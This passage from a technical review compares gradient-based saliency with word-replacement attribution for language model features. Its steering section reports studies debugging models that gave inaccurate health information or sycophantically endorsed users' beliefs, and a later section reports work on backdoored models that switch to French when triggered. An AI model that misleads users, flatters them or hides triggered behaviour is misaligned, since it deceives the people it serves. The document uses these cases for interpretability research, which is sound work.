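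These results are compatible with Li's because the two studies predicted different quantities. Li predicted the coefficients of a second SAE, which has its own selection rule. Guo and colleagues used an SAE only to decide what to subtract from the activation, and they kept the SAE's residual. After the subtraction, the model computed the answer without any TopK rule. In the three-feature example, suppose the output is the second entry of the activation minus the third. The output falls from 0.01 to −0.01, and the gradient predicts this fall of 0.02 exactly. The gradient for C's coefficient still predicts no change, although the coefficient rises by 1.01.

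The two studies also use different standards. Predicting the sign of one number is much easier than predicting the sizes of thousands of coefficients, and a prediction with the right sign can still be far too large or too small. Guo and colleagues found such errors when they added large multiples of a feature's direction to the activation. When the step equaled the feature's highest observed activation, the gradient still had the right sign for nearly all features. At five times that step, the gradient was off by more than half its own size for most features.

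### Choosing features for steering

Steering means adding or subtracting a feature's direction to change what a model writes. It provides a further test of feature rankings, because strengthening or weakening a feature that causes a behaviour should change that behaviour. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, used steering to compare two ways of choosing SAE features at OpenAI. Their SAEs typically have two million features, too many to steer or ablate one by one.

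In the first of two case studies, the model had learned to give inaccurate health information and had become misaligned in other ways too. They collected 35 pairs of completions, one misaligned and one acceptable, each pair from the same prompt. For each completion, they estimated how much the loss would rise if a feature's part of the activation took its average value:

estimated rise in loss = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

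where g is the gradient of the loss, a is the activation, and ā is the average activation over many prompts. If the slope along d is −0.3 and the activation lies 2 units above average in that direction, the estimated rise is 0.6. They averaged these estimates over the tokens of the prompt and took the difference between the misaligned and acceptable completions. The 100 features with the largest difference formed one set. The other set contained the 100 features whose activations differed most between the misaligned model and a separate, aligned one.

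More of the features chosen by attribution could steer the model towards or away from misalignment, and their average effect was larger. The second case study found the same result, using 148 pairs and a model that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. The same feature ranked first by attribution in both case studies. Strengthening it made completions provocative and aggressive, and it was the most effective feature for producing either misalignment or inappropriate endorsement.

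The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of gradients, because one set came from differences between completions by a single model and the other from differences between two models. The choice of contrast may therefore account for part of the advantage. Dupre la Tour and Mossing also warn that saturation makes the formula unreliable. The formula avoids the selection problem, because they ignored the SAE's encoder and used the activation's position along each direction.

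They distinguish their attribution method, which measures contribution, from the plain gradient, which measures sensitivity. This suggests using the gradient to look for new ways to steer a model, and attribution to explain what the model has already done.

Using neurons also avoids the TopK rule. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) ranked the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B by a modified gradient that treats attention weights and normalisation as fixed. They kept the highest-ranked neurons and set the rest to their averages. About 200 neurons reproduced almost all of the model's preference for the correct verb form. The modified gradient was better than integrated gradients for neurons but not for SAE features of the residual stream.

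### Massive activations

Some activations contain a few extremely large values, which models use to draw spare attention to particular tokens. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports that these values put 70 to 99.9 percent of the variance along a single direction in the middle layers of ten language models. An SAE has to reproduce that direction to reconstruct the activation well, but it can do so in many ways.

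For example, suppose the dominant direction is the first of two axes and the activation is (6, 0). One feature along that axis could reproduce it. So could two features with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each with a coefficient of 5. Their contributions are (3, 4) and (3, −4), and the second components cancel. Removing either feature makes the first component 3 too small and leaves an error of size 4 in the second, which was originally zero. These errors may make the model's predictions much worse even if neither feature has a meaning of its own.

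SAEs trained from different random weights learn different sets of such features. Delisle and Tan ranked the features of GPT-2 SAEs by how much removing each one raised the model's loss. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no close match in an SAE from another training run, compared with about 27 of 50 randomly chosen features. In four models, removing only the part of each top feature perpendicular to the dominant direction produced 88 to 100 percent of the loss increase caused by removing the whole feature, which fits the cancellation explanation.

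Gradient rankings have the same problem. In the table, the first number in each cell is the percentage of the top 50 features that have a match in another run. The second is the same percentage for new SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained on activations with the dominant direction removed. They added that direction back afterwards.

| Ranking method | GPT-2 | Pythia-1.4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
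|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 5.5 → 73.0 | 6.0 → 92.0 | 39.5 → 94.5 | 92.0 → 94.5 |
| Mean ablation | 4.0 → 71.5 | 2.0 → 92.0 | 39.5 → 93.0 | 95.0 → 94.5 |
| Gradient × activation | 12.5 → 83.5 | 6.0 → 89.5 | 17.0 → 93.0 | 16.0 → 46.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 7.0 → 82.0 | 10.0 → 90.5 | 11.0 → 96.5 | 31.0 → 88.0 |

The two-feature example suggests why gradient-based scores have the same problem. If the loss has a slope of 0.1 along the sideways axis, gradient × activation gives the two features scores of 0.4 and −0.4. These scores sum to zero, but the ranking uses absolute values, so both features look important.

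Gemma-2-9B is the model least dominated by one direction. Its ablation rankings were already reproducible, but its gradient rankings were not. The integrated gradients for this model hadn't fully converged, so the 31 percent figure is uncertain, but the low figure for gradient × activation doesn't depend on that kind of approximation.

The replacement distribution affects the match rate here too. In GPT-2, replacing a feature's coefficient at every token with values drawn from its whole distribution, including zeros, gave a match rate of 4 percent. Replacing it only where the feature was active, with other positive values, gave 83 percent. Positive substitutes probably preserve more of the cancellation. In Pythia-1.4B the second method reached only 27.5 percent, so avoiding zeros isn't a complete solution.

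For an existing SAE, Delisle and Tan suggest excluding from the ranking any feature whose direction has a squared cosine of 0.01 or more with the dominant direction. This removed 0.7 to 3.9 percent of the features in use. They then tried to switch a model's preference between "is" and "are" by patching five features from the top 50. For Pythia-1.4B, this never worked with the original ranking but worked 31.9 percent of the time with the filtered one.

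## What a disagreement says about trusting either measure

Saliency and replacement can rank words differently even when both are correct. Saliency measures whether a tiny shift in a word's embedding would change the feature's value, while replacement measures whether swapping in another word would change it.

A disagreement between the two measures points to an error only when someone uses one to estimate what the other measures. For example, the toy feature's slope for "not" greatly understates the effect of removing the word. Conversely, using 1 percent of the replacement effect to predict the effect of a 1 percent shift gives 0.0099, about fourteen times the actual 0.0007.

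Someone who studies a hidden feature usually wants to know how whole words affect it, because text changes a word at a time. That is a reason to prefer a measure that replaces words, but its scores can still be wrong.

### Is replacement the ground truth?

Recent work often treats the effect of removal as the truth about what matters. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) defines a token's influence as how removing it affects what a language model writes. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses the effect of removal as "ground truth" for training models to predict, for example, whether an answer would change if a hint were removed from the prompt.

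For one specific swap, such as replacing "not" with "never", running the network on the changed text gives the feature's new value, so no estimate is needed.

How much the feature depends on "not" varies with the replacement distribution, as it did for the toy feature, so replacement gives the ground truth only for the swap the researcher made. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) describes the same problem in flood detection from radar images, where occlusion can give conflicting results when the researcher changes its settings. Replacement also assigns no importance to a word that another word duplicates, and an unnatural substitute may change the feature's value for reasons unrelated to the word it replaced.

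### Why deletion tests favour replacement

A common way to grade word scores is to delete the highest-scoring words and see how far the output falls. If the test removes words the same way replacement does, no other measure can do better than replacement on the first word, because replacement's top-ranked word is by definition the one whose removal has the largest effect. When the test deletes several words, replacement can do worse than another measure, as it did against integrated gradients on Hao's counter network. A test that shifts each input very slightly would favour saliency, because it matches what saliency measures. Neither test can show which measure is better in general.

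Cohen-Wang and colleagues' experiment shows how this circularity arises. They trained a method that uses a model's attention weights to predict the effects of randomly removing sources, with 32 removals for each of 2,000 texts. They then graded it by how far the log-probability of the model's output fell when they removed the five top-ranked sources, and by how well its scores predicted the effects of other random removals. The method consistently beat the norm of the gradient.

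That result is useful for anyone who wants to estimate removal effects quickly, because the trained method ran more than eight times faster than a backward pass. It doesn't show that the gradient measures slopes incorrectly. The second test also puts a norm at a disadvantage, because a norm is never negative and so can't predict that a removal will raise the probability, as some do.

Researchers still regularly use deletion to test faithfulness. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) includes it among four such tests on six models, and one of the methods it tests is occlusion, which is itself a replacement measure. The differences between methods can also be small. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) used perturbations to compare a gradient method with two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation on 60 language model failures. Both propagation methods had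 a fix rate of 100 percent and the gradient method had 96.7 percent, a difference of two cases.

### Planting a cue

In a fairer test, the researcher chooses a word and trains the network to depend on it. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues did this with film reviews and Wikipedia comments in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021). They inserted made-up tokens into copies of real texts, labelled the copies according to those tokens alone, and trained classifiers on a mixture of altered and original texts.

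There were three kinds of planted cue. In the simplest, one token gives the label. In another, that token gives the label only if a particular second token is also present. In the last, two tokens appear in every altered text and their order gives the label.

To check that a classifier had learned the cue, they tested it on new texts in which only the planted tokens predicted the label. Accuracy was at least 99.7 percent in every case, while a classifier that had never seen the cue should do no better than guessing. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that human annotations can't confirm what a model relies on in this way.

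The table gives results for short film reviews, which average about 20 tokens. Each figure is the share of top-scoring tokens that were planted, counting the top one for the single-token cue and the top two for the others. LIME, the last method, masks many random sets of words and fits a linear model to the results.

| Method | LSTM, single token | LSTM, token in context | LSTM, ordered pair | BERT, single token | BERT, token in context | BERT, ordered pair |
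|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 95% | 50% | 51% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Mean of the gradient's entries | 28% | 23% | 28% | 41% | 44% | 42% |
| Gradient × input | 100% | 76% | 92% | 29% | 58% | 31% |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 100% | 72% | 83% | 29% | 58% | 31% |
| LIME | 100% | 84% | 85% | 98% | 88% | 77% |

The plain gradient norm was almost perfect on BERT. Its worst result across the nine combinations of dataset and cue was 87 percent, on reviews about ten times as long. On the LSTM, it found only about half the tokens of the two-token cues. To find both tokens there, a reader would have had to go down its ranking to 11th place on average for the context cue and 15th for the ordered pair.

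Gradient × input did much better than the norm on the LSTM's two-token cues and much worse on BERT. So which method works better can depend on the network, even for the same cue in the same texts, and a method's success on one network is little evidence of how well it will do on another. Bastings and colleagues recommend repeating the test for each new task and model.

They suggest that BERT's residual connections make its gradients less noisy, which would help the gradient norm. Gradient × input may fail for another reason. BERT rescales its embeddings to a standard size before the first layer. If the network ignores an embedding's length, the slope along the embedding is zero, and gradient × input has almost nothing to measure. The slope would also be zero at every point on the line from the zero vector to the embedding, which would explain why integrated gradients gave identical results.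 Starting from mask tokens instead raised the score of integrated gradients from 29 to 71 percent on the single-token cue.

Bastings and colleagues didn't test single-word replacement, which ought to suit the two-token cues because removing either token breaks the rule. LIME, the most similar method they tested, was fairly good on both networks, but its results depended on which token replaced the words. On BERT's context cue, its precision fell from 88 to 62 percent when they used the mask token instead of the unknown-word token.

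Ding and Koehn's verb-agreement test, from the same year, uses grammar instead of a planted cue. With an LSTM on newspaper sentences, gradient × input passed 45 percent of the time, no better than random scores would, while integrated gradients passed 82 percent.

One result is hard to interpret. A small transformer correctly predicted a singular verb for a sentence beginning "The fact that this happened two years ago and there was a recovery", yet all three gradient methods gave the highest score to a singular noun other than the subject, "fact". Either the network used the wrong noun or the three methods made the same error. Replacing each noun with a plural one would have helped to show which.

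### Known causes in recent language models

Newer tests apply the same idea to SAE features. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examines language models with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off, in this case switching to French. In layer 31 of an 8-billion-parameter model, three features ranked among the top 20 by gradient on 92, 92 and 68 percent of prompts. The paper uses this layer to show why gradients and interventions need separate treatment. A late feature may help produce French words without controlling whether the backdoor operates, so a high gradient score and a failed intervention can both be valid results.

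*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) tested whether feature scores could identify the SAE features whose activation changed when a sentence was edited. The test used GPT-2 Small and 100 pairs of sentences. Each edit either deleted the only sentiment word or added a sentiment clause to a neutral sentence. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best methods reached 0.792 for additions but only 0.520 for deletions.

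One suggested explanation is that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. A simpler one may be that the scores come from the shortened sentence, where the deleted word's features are probably inactive and so get little credit. Computing slopes on the sentence that contains the word is a safer way to find out what the word does to a feature.

In a separate experiment, they trained a small neural network, or probe, to predict sentiment from the SAE features. They scored each feature's contribution to the probe with gradient × input, integrated gradients and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values. Then they strengthened the features one at a time and measured how much this shifted GPT-2's own preference between "wonderful" and "awful". The three rankings correlated at 0.42 to 0.80 with one another, but at only 0.20 to 0.28 with the size of the effects, and none predicted their direction.

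This is good evidence that agreement between methods doesn't show that they are right. It is weaker evidence against gradients, because the scores explain the probe while the interventions act on GPT-2. A score could describe the probe perfectly and still fail this test if GPT-2 and the probe use different features.

### How often methods disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 said they often saw explanations of the same prediction disagree. To measure this on text, the researchers compared six methods on an LSTM that sorts news by topic, looking at each method's top 11 words, about a quarter of an average text.

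For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10 percent of the top words held the same rank in both lists. Exact rank is a strict standard, though, since two random orderings of 44 words would match at only 2.3 percent of positions. The plain gradient and gradient × input shared 61 percent of their top words, compared with 25 percent expected by chance. LIME's rank correlations with the other methods were between 0.4 and 0.6.

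None of the six methods replaces one word at a time, so these figures don't measure how often saliency and replacement disagree. The closest measurement is still the loose correlation Harbecke and Alt found between the size of the gradient and the spread of a classifier's output over plausible substitutes.

In a follow-up study, Krishna and colleagues showed people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86 percent of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

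A single method can also give different rankings on nearly identical networks. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) ranks words by the attention they receive in ten slightly altered copies of a language model. The average rank correlation between copies was 0.637, and 88 percent of neighbouring word pairs changed order in more than a tenth of the comparisons. Neighbours such as "very" and "good" carry overlapping information, so small changes to the weights can shift credit from one to the other. These results are for attention rather than saliency, but close rankings of overlapping words deserve caution with any method.

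*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats agreement between explanations as something developers can adjust during training. High agreement may therefore reflect the network's training, and it doesn't show that the explanations predict how replacing a word would affect the feature.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a limit on scores that are complete and linear. Complete scores add up to the output minus its average over a baseline. Linearity, in their sense, means that if the output is a sum of separate functions, one per input, each input's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

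The theorem concerns how the output behaves when one input moves within a small range around its actual value. For any two such behaviours, there are two models that each show one of them but receive the same score. In the worst case, therefore, someone who judges the behaviour by the score alone can't do better than random guessing. The theorem requires a rich enough class of models, such as ordinary neural networks, and a baseline that lies at least partly outside the range.

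Two functions of one input show why:

A(x) = x

B(x) = 3x − 2x²

A and B are both 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. With 0 as the baseline, completeness requires the score at x = 1 to be 1 for both. But A has a slope of 1 there and B has a slope of −1, so a small increase in x raises A and lowers B.

The theorem doesn't apply to plain saliency, which is not complete and has no baseline. The signed slopes distinguish A from B, but their absolute values don't. Bilodeau and colleagues state that the gradient can always detect whether an output is sensitive to small enough changes. This is true for any one smooth function, but they claim that a single distance works for a whole class of functions, which requires a limit on curvature. For example, Kx² has zero slope at x = 0 for every K, but with a large enough K it changes noticeably over any fixed distance.

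Single replacement isn't complete in general, so the theorem doesn't cover it directly, but the same counterexamples still work. Replacing 1 with 0 lowers both A and B by 1, so their slopes can't be inferred from the change. The general proof uses models that are sums of separate functions. For these models, the signed mean change under replacement equals the complete and linear score if the substitutes follow the baseline distribution.

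A replacement score can't stand in for a slope, but it does show what happens at the substitute, because the researcher has run the network there. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model directly in this way once someone has defined the question. In their example, a researcher checks whether changing ten inputs by 5 percent can move a model's output by more than 1 percent. For models whose output can't change too steeply, about 20,000 runs would detect this more than 90 percent of the time, with no false alarms. A single word is easier to check because the vocabulary is finite, so a researcher can run every substitute.

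They also tested the theory on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, training ten networks on each. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing on nearly every local task. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing. The experiments didn't include text.

### Working through one disagreement

An invented feature can show how to investigate a disagreement. The sentence is "a dull, tedious film and really not good", and the feature is

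h = σ(10n − 5) + 0.1s + 0.1 sin(2πf) + 0.5 min(1, d + t)

The inputs n, s, f, d and t stand for "not", "really", "film", "dull" and "tedious". Each is 1 when the word is present and 0 when a zero vector replaces it. The researcher doesn't know the formula and can only run the network and compute slopes.

The first job is to compute both measures for every word, keeping the feature and its position in the sentence the same.

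| Word | Saliency | Change in h with a zero vector |
|---|---|---|
| film | 0.628 | 0 |
| really | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| not | 0.066 | 0.987 |
| dull | 0 | 0 |
| tedious | 0 | 0 |

"Film" scores high on saliency and low on replacement, while "not" scores low on saliency and high on replacement. To find out why, the researcher runs the network at points on the line between each word's embedding and the zero vector.

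| Share of the embedding left | 100% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h as "not" fades | 1.593 | 1.524 | 1.100 | 0.676 | 0.607 |
| h as "film" fades | 1.593 | 1.493 | 1.593 | 1.693 | 1.593 |

As "not" fades, the feature's value stays almost level and then drops, so saturation explains the low slope. As "film" fades, the value dips, rises and returns to where it began, so removing the word has no net effect despite the slope at the start. The reliability score for attribution patching would flag "not" but miss "film", because the curve for "film" has no curvature at the actual word.

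These intermediate points aren't words, so the next step is to try real substitutes. If a language model often proposes other negations, the score for "not" falls, as before. Excluding those negations brings it back to 0.987, so the substitutes caused the drop. Now suppose "movie" has f = 0.9. Replacing "film" with "movie" lowers the feature by 0.059, close to the 0.063 that the slope predicts. The slope therefore predicts the effect of a near-synonym well, but not the effect of removing the word.

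"Dull" and "tedious" score zero on both measures, so a researcher who looked only at disagreements would ignore them, even though replacing both at once lowers the feature by 0.5. The sentence has nine tokens, counting the comma, so testing every pair takes 36 runs. A pair deserves attention when its joint effect differs from the sum of the two single effects.

The researcher can report that the feature depends strongly on "not", that "dull" and "tedious" can each compensate for the other, and that "film" matters slightly when the substitute is a close synonym. The report should include the substitutes, the method used to reduce the gradient to one number, and the position at which the feature was read. It should also state that groups of three or more words remain untested. This sentence alone has 84 possible triples, and the feature could depend on any of them in a way that testing single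 words and pairs doesn't reveal.
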